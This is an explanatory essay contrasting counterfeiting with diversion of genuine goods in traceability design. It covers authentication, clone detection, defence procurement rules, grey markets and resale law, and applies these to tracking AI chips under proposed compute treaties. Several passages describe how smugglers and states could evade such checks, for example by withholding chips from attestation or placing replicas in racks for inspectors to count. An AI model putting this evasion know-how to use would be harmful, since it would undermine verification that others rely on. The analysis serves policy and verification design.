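# Diversion of genuine items versus counterfeiting in traceability design

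## Two different questions: is it genuine, and where did it go?

Traceability is the ability to find out where an object came from, what has happened to it and where it is now. Manufacturers create it by marking their goods, usually with a number, and keeping records against that number. The everyday reason for doing this is product recalls. A bakery that learns of salmonella in one delivery of eggs needs a record of which cakes contain those eggs so that it can pull them and leave the rest on the shelf. GS1 (2015), the organisation behind the standards for retail barcodes, lists many other reasons in its *Global Traceability Standard*, including legal compliance, logistics, quality control, brand protection and the fight against counterfeits.

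An identifying number that helps show whether an item is genuine may do little to show where it went. A customs officer looking for fakes wants to know whether an item is genuine. A government that restricts exports, or a brand owner who has licensed one dealer per country, wants to know where the genuine items went. Most anti-counterfeiting schemes help the officer but do very little for the government. The difference now matters for computer chips too, because several proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit who may hold the most powerful chips, and where.

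### Numbers, records and registries

Goods can be identified at three levels, which GS1 (2017) sets out in a later edition of the same standard. A product code identifies the kind of thing (this brand of aspirin, 100 tablets). A batch number identifies a smaller group, such as the units from one production run. A serial number identifies a single unit. Serialization means giving every unit its own number and recording it in a database. A batch number is of little use for showing that a particular bottle has been diverted, because thousands of other bottles carry the same number and most of them are where they should be.

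People use such records in two directions. Tracing works backward from an item to its earlier holders, such as from the bad cake to the bakery and from the bakery to the farm. Tracking follows an item forward from its maker to its present holder or place. A farm that finds the infection in its own hens tracks forward to every bakery it supplied. GS1 expects each firm to know at least one step up and one step down the chain. Nobody needs to see the whole chain, so an investigator following an item across five firms may have to ask all five.

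Tracing can start only once somebody has found an item, whereas tracking can start from the maker's records. Tracking can therefore lead an investigator to an item that nobody has seen for a year, but only if each holder has reported the next one. GS1 describes its basic model as one for "known and trusted chains of custody or ownership". That model suits a recall of cake made with bad eggs, because everyone in the chain wants the eggs found. A dealer who is secretly selling goods into a forbidden country will not report the next holder, or will invent one.

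A registry, such as the one for cars, records which units exist, who holds them and where. For AI chips, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central registry that would enter each chip at manufacture and record its owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that follows each chip until its destruction, and compares this to the accounting that states already do for nuclear material. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the chain of custody also establishes responsibility. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder answers for it. This gives every holder a reason to be careful about the next buyer, but it doesn't locate the missing chip.

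Inspectors can partly check a registry by visiting data centres. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, countries report their data centres and count the chips inside, and inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the expected chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. These visits test correctness, which means that everything declared is as declared. It is much harder to test completeness, which means that the declaring party left out nothing it should have declared, because a sample drawn from a list can't include anything missing from the list.

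### Counterfeit and diverted goods

A counterfeit is an item whose maker, type, age or condition has been misrepresented. Examples include a fake handbag and a worn car part that a dealer has cleaned up and sold as new. Diversion is the movement of a genuine item to a place, holder or use that a rule or contract does not allow. The rule might be a state's export ban, and the contract might be a dealer's promise to sell only in Portugal.

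The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes counterfeiting from diversion in *Definitions of Suspect Product and Illegitimate Product for Verification Obligations* (2023), its guidance on a 2013 law that requires drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies to look out for illegitimate medicines. A medicine can count as illegitimate if there is credible evidence that it is "counterfeit, diverted, or stolen", and the agency defines each of the three words separately. A counterfeit drug carries, without authorisation, the name or mark of a company that did not make, pack or distribute it. This is narrower than the general definition above, since it concerns only who handled the drug. A diverted drug is one that left the American supply chain and came back in, for instance after a pharmacy had dispensed it to a patient, or one that was labelled for sale in another country but sold into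 the American chain. The drug itself need not be defective in either case. A stolen drug is usually genuine too. The FDA lists theft separately, but it is a form of diversion in the broad sense because the thief is not authorised to hold the drug.

The grey market is trade in genuine goods outside the channels the manufacturer authorised. The American Pet Products Association tells its members, "By definition, gray market goods will always be genuine." Parallel trade is the import of genuine goods from a cheaper market without the brand owner's consent. It is often lawful, but brand owners still object to it. The International Trademark Association's *Fact Sheet* on cross-border trade mentions lost revenue and trouble with warranties and recall notices.

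Whether an item is genuine is a separate question from whether it is in a permitted place, so there are four combinations. "Place" here also covers who holds the item and how it is used. The examples in the table all concern one brand of tablets.

| | Permitted place | Forbidden place |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine** | The maker's tablets, in a box for the US market, on the shelf of a US pharmacy | The same maker's tablets, in a box for a foreign market, in the stock of a US wholesaler |
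| **Counterfeit** | Chalk tablets, in a copy of the US box, on the shelf of a US pharmacy | Chalk tablets, in a copy of the foreign box, in the stock of a US wholesaler |

A counterfeit is in a permitted place if the rules would allow the genuine item there, though no rule permits the counterfeit itself. Counterfeits do get into such places, and the World Health Organization accepts in *Country experiences on implementation of traceability for medical products* (2025) that even a national numbering scheme may not keep all of them out.

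Authentication means testing whether an item is what the person presenting it claims it is. The techniques, which range from holograms to secret keys stored inside a chip, can separate the top row of the table from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right. Suppose two bottles leave the factory in the same crate, and one goes to the pharmacy while a dealer diverts the other. The tablets are chemically the same, the holograms match, and the maker issued both serial numbers. A test that examines only the bottle will therefore correctly report both as genuine.

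The diverted tablets in the table seem to be an exception, because a pharmacist could spot their foreign box at once. But she would be relying on a destination that the maker chose to print on the box, and on knowing which country she is in and what its rules allow. Whether the tablets count as diverted depends on those rules. The FDA does not treat a medicine as diverted merely because a firm obtained it through the agency's own action to relieve a drug shortage, so a foreign box can move from the right-hand column to the left without any physical change. And a bottle that a patient has sold back into the trade carries an ordinary American label, so the label doesn't reveal the diversion.

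Serial numbers help more than labels do. If the pharmacist looks up the number and finds that the unit should be in Lisbon, she has good reason to suspect diversion. Her suspicion rests on the registry entry, since authentication only assured her that she was looking up the right unit. She should still be a little careful, because there may be an innocent explanation. The FDA reminds firms that stock can be lost without being stolen, and that a discrepancy in the tracing information may be a clerical error.

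The examiner also needs physical access to the bottle. If its holder keeps it in a locked warehouse, no examiner can test it, and a better test would make no difference.

### Accelerators, and why treaties would count them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. Accelerators differ a great deal in speed, so the number of them in a building is a poor guide to what their owner can do. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that estimates the world's computing power, calculates it as follows:

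H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The performance figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ. Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers and others count 16-bit ones, but the ratio between two chips is usually the same either way. By January 2026 the world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

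Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed AI treaties in *How to Catch a GPU* and observe that they largely rely on controlling AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe to do so. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A government can count chips and find large collections of them, so limiting chips is a workable way to limit training. Their draft would therefore confine any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about seven TPUv7s, or roughly a millionth of the January 2026 stock) to declared and monitored sites. It would also track new chips from the factory onward, because each party would suspect the others of running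 a secret project on undeclared chips.

A secret project needs chips that work, and the obvious way to get them is to buy genuine accelerators through a front company or keep back some that the state or its firms already own. All of these chips would pass an authenticity test. They belong in the upper right cell of the table, and their holder has every reason not to present them for examination. A registry that begins with the treaty will also miss an older chip unless its owner declares it or somebody finds it, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for existing chips as a separate problem from tracking new ones.

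The thesis to test is that hiding genuine accelerators, the main concern for a treaty, is largely outside the problem that anti-counterfeiting measures address. There are exceptions, such as an owner who ships the working chips away and fills the racks with replicas for the inspectors to count. The thesis also assumes that chip makers report every unit they produce and that the registry's operator records those reports honestly. If either cheats, a chip can exist without ever having had an entry, and comparing the registry with the chips in the racks will not show that it is missing.

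## What authentication proves, and what it leaves open

Every authentication technique compares some feature of the item with a stored reference, such as a sample hologram in a customs office, a list of serial numbers on a server, or a measurement the maker took before the item left the factory. An item passes if the feature matches the reference. How much the examiner learns from a match depends on how easily a wrong item could also match and on what the reference recorded.

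### Marks and serial numbers

The simplest way to authenticate an item is to give it a mark that is hard to copy. Some marks are visible, such as holograms, colour-shifting inks and watermarks. The examiner compares the mark with a genuine one, preferably on a real sample. Hidden marks are checked the same way, but she needs equipment to see them, such as an ultraviolet lamp for invisible ink. In *Survey of techniques for the fight against counterfeit goods*, a report for the European Commission, Baldini, Nai Fovino and colleagues (2015) liken hidden marks to "security by obscurity" because the makers keep the details from almost everyone.

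A mark that passes authentication is either real or a very good copy, and even a real mark can be on a fake product. Baldini and colleagues list several ways to counterfeit a medicine. In one, counterfeiters collect discarded genuine packs and fill them with something else, so the hologram passes because it is real, even though the medicine is fake.

A serial-number lookup checks whether the maker issued the number on an item. A pass shows that the maker gave the number to some unit, though not necessarily this one. If the maker numbers its goods in sequence, a counterfeiter who owns unit 5,017 can guess that there is a unit 5,018. Random-looking numbers prevent such guesses, but he can still copy a genuine unit's number onto a thousand fakes, and each will pass until somebody notices the repeats.

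If the database records the market for which the maker intended each unit, the system can flag numbers that turn up "in the wrong market", as Baldini and colleagues point out. They add that shoppers who scan codes with their phones can expose diverted goods as well as counterfeit ones. Anti-counterfeiting measures generally miss diversion, and these checks can catch it only if the registry entry lists the intended market, as with the bottle that should have been in Lisbon. A database with only valid numbers would return the same answer wherever the unit was scanned.

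### Testing the item itself

An examiner who doesn't trust the label can test the item against known genuine samples. For computer chips, estimates from 2013 put the cost at about five cents a chip for a visual check and a wipe of acetone to see whether the printed markings come off. They put an X-ray, or opening the package to look at the silicon, at $125, and a full test of a complex chip's functions at $5,000 plus $7.50 per chip.

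Laboratories use several of the tests to check whether a chip has been used before. In scanning acoustic microscopy, the examiner sends ultrasound into the chip's package and builds an image from the echoes. The image can show layers that have separated, or an old surface under a new black coating that a counterfeiter added to hide the original markings. Reading these images takes judgement, and in one trial some of the experts failed to identify counterfeit chips. Thermogravimetric analysis needs less judgement. The laboratory heats a sample, records how its weight falls as the material breaks down, and compares the curve with that of an original part. But this destroys the sample, so a laboratory can't test every chip in a delivery this way.

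Another test uses the fact that signals travel through a chip more slowly as it ages. The examiner runs the same workload many times, measures the delay along selected paths, and compares the results with a library of measurements from new chips of the same model. Baldini and colleagues report accuracy of 98 to 100 percent. However, the manufacturer has to build the library while the chips are new, and heat or humidity can also slow a chip down.

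When a chip passes tests like these, the examiner has found no difference from the reference in the properties she measured, but she hasn't proved that the chip is genuine. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards for the aerospace industry, states in its *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic". According to SAE International, the buyer would need a known, unbroken chain of custody back to the maker to confirm that. So even for deciding whether a part is genuine, the best evidence is a record of where it has been.

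### Secrets inside the chip

Two chips from the same production line differ slightly because of accidents in manufacturing that nobody can control or repeat. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns these differences into numbers. Before the chip is sold, the maker feeds the circuit a series of inputs, called challenges, and records the outputs. An examiner can later repeat a challenge and compare the output with the recorded one, allowing for electrical noise. A match is good evidence that this is the same piece of silicon that the maker measured. Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues mention the technique in *Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* as an option for RFID tags (the small wireless labels on clothing and shipping cases), because the circuit needs very little extra hardware.

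Cryptographic challenge and response uses a secret key instead of accidental differences. It works as follows:

1. The maker stores a secret key inside the chip.
2. The examiner's computer sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip combines the number with its key and returns the result.
4. The computer checks the result, either by doing the same calculation with its own copy of the key or by using a matching public key that cannot produce such results itself.

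In attestation, a chip proves its identity with a stored secret key. Each exchange uses a new random number, so a counterfeiter gains nothing by recording an exchange and replaying it later. A pass shows that whatever responded can use the key. Normally that is the chip, but an attacker who extracts the key can build something else that passes.

How hard the key is to extract depends on how much the maker spends to protect it. Lehtonen and colleagues doubted that cheap radio tags would be fully protected in the foreseeable future, because a reasonably secure device must be roughly as complex as a smart card, and a company that tags millions of items wants the cheapest tag. AI accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the cost of a well-protected key matters much less.

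The US defence research agency DARPA tried to bring this kind of protection to ordinary chips at very low cost. Its project, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* (SHIELD), aimed to make counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable. In January 2015, the agency awarded contracts of $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper Laboratory, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015).

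The contractors developed a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square, smaller than a grain of fine sand. The manufacturer puts it inside the package of the chip to be protected. According to SRI's description, published by DARPA (2018), the examiner holds a radio reader close to the package, and the reader authenticates the dielet by communicating over the internet with a remote verification server. The military electronics association AFCEA reported a cost of less than one cent per dielet, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices.

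SHIELD's recorded outcome is a set of technologies that DARPA passed to another programme. DARPA (2020) announced that Northrop Grumman and IBM would use them as the starting point for an "Asset Management Infrastructure", part of a project on designing secure chips and managing them over their lives. The dielet could identify a chip, but keeping track of many chips for years required additional infrastructure. The dielet also draws its power from the reader, so a protected chip transmits nothing while it sits in a warehouse without one.

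### One number in two places

When a counterfeiter copies a valid number, two items share it. Clone detection is the search for scans that conflict as a result. For example, if readers scan unit 123 in Hamburg at noon and in Naples ten minutes later, at least one of the two items is a copy.

Copies are harder to detect when scan records are incomplete. Readers miss tags, particularly when a whole pallet passes at once, and some firms withhold their data because it would reveal details of their business. Zanetti, Capkun and Juels (2013), in *Tailing RFID Tags for Clone Detection*, call the resulting gaps "blind zones". A copy can enter the supply chain in a blind zone, and the scans may then look as if they came from a single item.

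Lehtonen and colleagues proposed writing a new random number to the tag at every scan, with a copy on a central server. At the next scan the server compares the two. Suppose a counterfeiter copies a tag while its random number is 41. There are three possible outcomes:

- A reader scans the genuine tag first and changes its number to 87. When the copy arrives with 41, the server raises an alarm.
- A reader scans the copy first. The copy passes and receives a new number, and the alarm comes when the genuine tag arrives with 41.
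- Nobody ever scans the genuine tag again. The copy passes every time.

An alarm therefore shows that someone has cloned the tag, but a person still has to inspect the items to find out which is the fake. Guessing is hopeless for the counterfeiter, since a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. His chances depend almost entirely on whether the genuine tag comes back. Let Θ be the probability that a reader will scan the genuine tag at least once more. If the copy is also scanned, the probability of detecting the cloning at some point is simply Θ. The probability of stopping the copy at its very first scan is lower, and Lehtonen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

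P(copy stopped at first scan) = Θ × P(T_update ÷ 2 < T_attack)

T_update is the time between scans of the genuine tag, so the average wait for the next scan is half of T_update. T_attack is the time from copying the tag to the first scan of the copy. If the counterfeiter acts quickly, the copy will usually pass its first scan before the genuine tag's number changes.

Zanetti and colleagues designed their method, tailing, to cope better with blind zones. Each tag carries a short row of random bits, called the tail, and a pointer to the bit that a reader wrote most recently. Each participating reader moves the pointer by one place, writes a random bit there and records the result. A central detector sorts the records for each serial number by time and checks that, from one record to the next, the pointer has moved by one place and no other bit has changed. A single tag passes this check as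 long as the readers work properly. A genuine tag and its copy pass different readers, so their tails become different, and the check fails where their records alternate. The difference stays on the tags through a blind zone and can show up at the next scan.

Some tag readers will fail to report, so the detector tolerates up to three missing records in a row if they would explain a mismatch. The researchers tested this version on a simulated supply chain with one manufacturer, six distributors and eight retailers. They ran the simulation ten times, each time covering two months of production with 1,000 genuine products and 10 counterfeits a day. Readers missed tags, failed to write to them and failed to report, each about 5 percent of the time, so more than 60 percent of the item histories contained at least one inconsistency.

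Tailing caught 93 percent of the clones when one broken pair triggered an alarm, with false alarms for 0.95 percent of the genuine items. Requiring two broken pairs reduced detection to 80 percent and eliminated the false alarms. In the same simulation, the earlier method of Lehtonen and colleagues caught 94 percent of the clones, but its false-alarm rate was 35 percent. Raising its threshold until the false alarms stopped reduced detection to 38 percent.

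With about 1,000 genuine products a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 percent means nine or ten false alarms, roughly as many as the clones caught. A company that finds inspections expensive might well prefer the stricter setting. Tailing also depends on most firms being honest. The detection rate fell to 74 percent when a counterfeiter controlled 3 of the 15 firms, and to 6 percent when a counterfeiter controlled 12. These results come from simulations, which assume that every genuine product has a tag nobody can remove.

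Now suppose no one has copied anything, but a distributor sends the genuine unit 123 to a forbidden country instead of to its retailer. The unit still has only one tag and one tail. If nobody in the forbidden country scans it, its history stops and the detector raises no alarm because it has no new pair to check. If a participating reader does scan it, the detector still raises no alarm because the pointer and the bits follow correctly from the last record.

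Recalls and misdeliveries regularly send genuine goods along unusual routes. Zanetti and colleagues intended their method to be "unaffected by extraordinary flow deviations" like these, and they count this as an advantage. They also assume that the adversary can't change a genuine product's route, which excludes diversion from the problem they address.

Other kinds of clone detection can catch a diverted item by accident. Lehtonen and colleagues describe an earlier system with a model of which firms trade with each other. If a tag is scanned at one firm and then at another that doesn't trade with it, the system treats the second scan as coming from a clone. A genuine item sold to the wrong firm could trigger the same alarm. A medicine that a patient has sold back into the trade could also trigger an alarm if the pharmacy had closed its serial number at the first sale. Both alarms depend on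 a scan by a firm in the scheme, so a careful diverter will sell to a firm outside it.

### The rules for electronic parts

Weapons and aircraft stay in service long after manufacturers have stopped making the chips inside them. Their maintainers may have to buy old stock from brokers, which is one way counterfeits enter the supply chain. Baldini and colleagues divide counterfeit electronics into six types, which the table lists. The last column shows whether a challenge would reveal the fraud for a chip with a secret key of the kind described above.

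| Type | What has happened | Would a secret key reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | Someone copied the design by taking a chip apart or stealing the plans | Yes, unless he also obtained a valid key |
| Overproduced | A contract factory made extra units and sold them itself | Only if the factory can't install valid keys on its own |
| Out of specification | A chip failed the factory's tests and someone sold it anyway | Only if the maker withheld or cancelled its key |
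| Recycled | A dealer took a chip out of old equipment and sold it as new | No, because the old chip still has its key |
| Remarked | A dealer changed the printed model or grade | Yes, if the maker's records link the key to the true model |
| Tampered | Someone altered the inside of the part | Not reliably, because the key may still work |

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) contains two clauses on the subject for US defence contracts. The first, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), defines a counterfeit part as an unlawful or unauthorised reproduction, substitution or alteration that someone has knowingly misrepresented as an authentic, unmodified part. The definition expressly includes used parts sold as new and parts with a false serial number, grade, lot number or date code. Larger contractors must maintain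 a system with twelve elements, including staff training, inspection and testing, control of obsolete parts, and reporting to a database that government and industry share.

The second clause, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets the order in which contractors must look for suppliers. They must first try the original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, and firms that buy only from these. If the part is out of production and none of them has it in stock, the contractor may use another supplier that it has vetted and whose parts it takes responsibility for. If it has to buy from anyone else, or can't confirm that a part is new, it must notify the government and have the part inspected, tested and authenticated.

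The same clause requires any contractor that is neither the maker of a part nor an authorised supplier to have processes for following the part from its original manufacturer until the government accepts the product. The clause calls this "tracking", though it really means tracing back from the part in hand. If the contractor cannot establish a part's history, it must test the part.

If a manufacturer makes 10,000 chips and a defence contractor buys 100 of them from a dealer, the contractor must be able to show where those 100 came from. The clause does not require anyone to find out what happened to the other 9,900 or to track the 100 after delivery. The main restriction on where a part may go next is in the first clause, which forbids the contractor to return suspected counterfeits to the seller or the supply chain until someone has determined that they are authentic.

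SAE International divides the same work into separate standards for the different groups that handle the parts. *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (November 2025) is for organisations that buy parts and build them into equipment. *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023) is for independent distributors, and covers how to find reliable sources, control suspect stock and report incidents. AS6171 contains the test methods to use once a buyer has decided to accept parts whose chain of custody is unknown. Its current revision is AS6171A, *Test Methods Standard* (2018). SAE International reaffirmed the companion document on electrical tests, *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods*, in 2022.

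The US government has recently rewritten much of its procurement law without changing this purpose. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) took effect in February 2026 and kept both clauses. *246.870-0 Scope* (2026) still gives the regulation's purpose as preventing counterfeit and suspect parts "from entering the supply chain", whereas a rule against diversion would cover genuine parts leaving it.

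### Used chips, borrowed labels and factory overruns

A counterfeit is a misrepresented item, so whether a chip is counterfeit can depend on what the seller says about it. If a dealer pulls a ten-year-old chip out of a scrapped server, the chip is genuine if he sells it as used but counterfeit if he sells it as new. In both cases its serial number is valid, its secret key works and its physically unclonable function gives the recorded outputs, because these identify the chip but don't measure its age. To detect that a chip sold as new is used, the buyer needs a test for wear or a record showing that the maker first sold it ten years ago.

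A genuine label can be attached to the wrong item, so authenticating the label does not prove that the item is genuine. The best defence is to make the label hard to separate from the item, for example by building the secret into the item's own silicon. Even then, the examiner has to know which object returned the answer, a problem that comes up again with replica servers.

Authentication can expose diversion when the diverter has had to forge something, but not when he can leave the item unaltered. Thieves sometimes put stolen genuine medicines into counterfeit packs to sell them, and an inspector who tests the pack will find the forgery and, with it, the theft. In electronics, a reseller might change a chip's serial number to hide which dealer leaked it. Passing off the altered chip as authentic would make it a counterfeit under the American definition.

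Overproduction is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a brand owner orders 10,000 chips from a contract factory, and the factory makes 11,000 and secretly sells the extra 1,000. Baldini and colleagues count the extra chips as counterfeit if the factory used different components or materials, which are often of lower quality. If the extra chips are identical to the ordered ones, they call the overproduction "a contract policing issue". The American clause seems stricter, because identical extra chips are still an unauthorised reproduction and the factory may well be passing them off as authorised stock.

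The survey's distinction is the more useful one here. If the factory made the extra thousand chips to a lower standard, the buyer gets a worse product than he was told, and physical tests may detect the difference. If the chips are identical to the rest, their maker, type, age and condition are all as stated, but the factory has diverted them by selling them to someone the contract did not allow. No physical comparison will separate them from the rest. The brand owner could detect them by looking up their serial numbers if it issued those numbers itself, but not if the factory can create valid entries.

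### Why a better test doesn't find diverted items

A little probability shows how little a pass reveals about place. Imagine 1,000 genuine chips, of which smugglers have diverted 100. An examiner picks one at random, and before she tests it the odds of diversion are 100 to 900. Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

odds of diversion after a pass = odds before × P(pass if diverted) ÷ P(pass if not diverted)

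If the smugglers have not altered the chips, smuggled chips are as likely to pass the test as other genuine chips, so the odds remain 100 to 900. Improving the test so that it passes 99.9 percent of genuine chips instead of 95 percent raises both probabilities equally and doesn't change the odds. The examiner needs a fact that differs between the two groups, such as a registry entry that puts this chip in another country.

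Authentication also requires a chip to test, and victims of counterfeiting have more reason to provide one than buyers of smuggled chips. A contractor who buys a counterfeit part has been defrauded, so he wants to find out and will pay for X-rays to do so. The buyer of a smuggled accelerator has received what he ordered. He may authenticate it himself, since smugglers can sell fakes too, but he will avoid any check that reports to the maker's server, because the server might record where the request came from. Some proposals would estimate a chip's location by timing its attestation replies, but this works only if the holder lets the chip reply.

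## Grey markets and parallel trade: why genuine goods leave their channel

A genuine item usually leaves its intended channel because someone can sell it for more elsewhere. The move counts as diversion if a rule or contract forbids the item's new location, holder or use.

A sale can be diversion under one rule and not under another. Suppose a Polish dealer promises a manufacturer that he will sell only in Poland, then sells fifty servers to a shop in Berlin. The sale counts as diversion because it breaches his contract, but it probably breaks no customs or export law, and the shop never promised the manufacturer anything. The table shows five things that could happen to one genuine server.

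| Name | What happens to the server | Whose rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a dealer's contract | The Polish dealer sells it to the shop in Berlin | The manufacturer's, through its contract with the dealer |
| Parallel trade | A trader buys it from a Polish shop and resells it in Germany | Often nobody's, unless the law lets the brand owner block the import |
| Theft | A driver takes it from his lorry and sells it | The owner's, through property law |
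| Overproduction | A contract factory builds it in excess of the order and sells it secretly | The brand owner's, through its contract with the factory |
| Export-control violation | A trader ships it abroad without the licence that his government requires | The government's |

An authenticity test gives the same result in every row because the server is the same. Every row describes diversion, except parallel trade that breaks no rule. One act can belong in several rows, for instance if the driver exports the server he stole.

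The rows differ in who has a reason to look for the server. An owner whose server is stolen will probably call the police the same day. A manufacturer whose server has gone to a forbidden country has already received the full price, and may not find out until a government asks about it.

### What a price gap is worth

Manufacturers charge different prices in different countries, partly because some customers can afford more than others. Suppose a manufacturer sells a box of tablets for €100 in one country and €200 in another. A trader buys boxes in the first country, spends €20 a box on transport and new labels, and sells them to pharmacists in the second for €180. He makes €60 a box and the pharmacists save €20. The manufacturer receives €100 for a box that replaces one it could have sold for €200.

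Parallel trade is generally lawful within the European Union. Oxera's *Shades of grey* (2008) put parallel trade in medicines between member states at about €4.3 billion in 2006 and described it as "a form of international arbitrage".

If the trade is illegal, the trader also has to consider the chance of getting caught. Let q be the probability that the authorities catch a given box, and F the fine for each box they catch. He loses the box as well, so:

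expected profit per box = (1 − q) × €180 − €120 − q × F

| Chance of being caught | Loses the box only | Also pays a €120 fine | Also pays a €420 fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €60 | €60 | €60 |
| 5% | €51 | €45 | €30 |
| 10% | €42 | €30 | €0 |
| 20% | €24 | €0 | −€60 |

Confiscation alone removes his profit only if the authorities catch a third of the boxes. With a €420 fine on top, one box in ten is enough. In general, the trade stops paying when q reaches this level:

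break-even q = (selling price − costs) ÷ (selling price + fine)

A wider price gap raises the break-even point. If the trader could buy the same box for €10 instead of €100, his costs would be €30, and confiscation alone would deter him only if it took at least 83 percent of the boxes.

A price gap can also arise inside one country. Suppose a hospital needs 500 network switches, and the manufacturer offers a dealer a large discount for that sale. The dealer could claim that the hospital needs 800 and sell the other 300 to a broker. *When channel incentives backfire* (2011), by AGMA and Deloitte, describes a direct link between abused discounts of this general kind and the grey market in technology. AGMA is an association of technology companies that campaigns against the grey market, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious.

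Reliable figures for the size of this trade are scarce, because a manufacturer's accounts record a switch that a dealer later resells to a broker as an ordinary sale. A 1999 estimate put unauthorised imports into the European Union at 5 percent of consumer electronics, 5 to 10 percent of clothing and up to 13 percent of cosmetics and perfumes. It is much too old to indicate the size of today's trade in servers.

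### What the owner loses at the first sale

A brand owner may try to stop a parallel trader by suing for infringement of its trade mark, copyright or patent. Exhaustion of rights limits such suits. Once the owner has sold an item, it has used up much of its legal power over that item, and the buyer may resell it. This is why a second-hand bookshop doesn't need permission from publishers. Legal systems differ on whether a sale abroad has the same effect.

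The leading European case is *Silhouette International Schmied GmbH & Co. KG v Hartlauer Handelsgesellschaft mbH*, decided by the European Court of Justice in 1998. In October 1995 Silhouette, an Austrian maker of expensive spectacles, sold 21,000 out-of-fashion frames to a Bulgarian company for $261,450, or about $12 each. It told its representative to instruct the buyer to resell them only in Bulgaria or the former Soviet Union. By December the frames were on sale in Austria at Hartlauer, a discount chain that Silhouette refused to supply because it thought selling there would harm its image.

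The frames were genuine, and the Austrian courts could not establish whether the representative had passed on the instruction or who had sold the frames to Hartlauer. The European court nevertheless ruled that a sale outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU and three neighbouring countries, does not exhaust the trade mark owner's rights inside it. Member states could not choose a more permissive rule, because the same goods would then be lawful to sell in one state and unlawful in another. Silhouette still had to get an injunction under Austrian law to stop Hartlauer's sales.

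Three years later, in *Davidoff* (2001), the same court held that a trader cannot infer the owner's consent to resale in the EEA merely because the sales contract contains no restriction. The trader needs unequivocal evidence of consent. Whether a trader may resell trade-marked goods in the EEA therefore depends heavily on where they were first sold. In 1995, a trader could buy frames in Portugal and sell them in Austria, but could not do the same with identical frames from Bulgaria, which was then outside the EEA.

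American law is more generous to resellers of copyrighted and patented goods. Supap Kirtsaeng, a Thai student in the United States, helped pay for his education by reselling textbooks his family bought in Thai bookshops. The publisher, John Wiley & Sons, sued him for copyright infringement. According to Mann, in *Justices reject publisher's claims in gray-market copyright case* (2013), he made a net profit of around $100,000, and the trial court ordered him to pay $600,000.

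The Supreme Court ruled for Kirtsaeng, six to three. The statute allows the owner of a copy "lawfully made under this title" to resell it, and the majority held that this phrase concerns whether the copying was lawful, not where it took place. Justice Breyer worried that the publisher's reading would require libraries to get permission before lending books printed abroad. The Thai editions carried a notice against taking them into the United States without permission, according to Justia's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc*, but the notice did not make Kirtsaeng's resale unlawful.

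The U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle to patents in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at about 20 percent off to customers who promised to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. It also put a microchip in each discounted cartridge to prevent reuse. Other companies bought the empties, bypassed the chip, refilled the cartridges and sold them cheaply. They also imported cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad.

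Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost on both groups of cartridges. The court held that a sale ends the seller's patent rights in the item, regardless of the contract's terms or where the sale takes place. Lexmark could still enforce the contracts, but only against the customers who had signed them. Justice Ginsburg agreed about the American sales but dissented about the foreign ones. In her view, an American patent gives no protection abroad, so a sale abroad should not end those rights.

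Exhaustion has no effect on export controls. A trader who has lawfully bought an accelerator may still need a licence to ship it to a country covered by an export ban.

### Why makers rarely follow goods after the sale

These rules leave a manufacturer with little authority to ask where its goods have gone. It can require its dealers by contract to report this, but the dealers' customers, and anyone who buys from them, have signed no such contract. If the resale is lawful, the manufacturer usually has no right to demand those buyers' names.

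Honest traders also have a commercial reason to keep their sources secret. If Silhouette had learned who supplied Hartlauer, it could have stopped selling to that supplier. A full tracking system would therefore help a brand owner shut down lawful competition as well as find goods where they may not be sold, so parallel traders would have good reason to resist it. A company that pays for its own numbering scheme will usually record items only while they are held by firms bound by its contracts. A legislature can require later holders to report too, as some have done for medicines.

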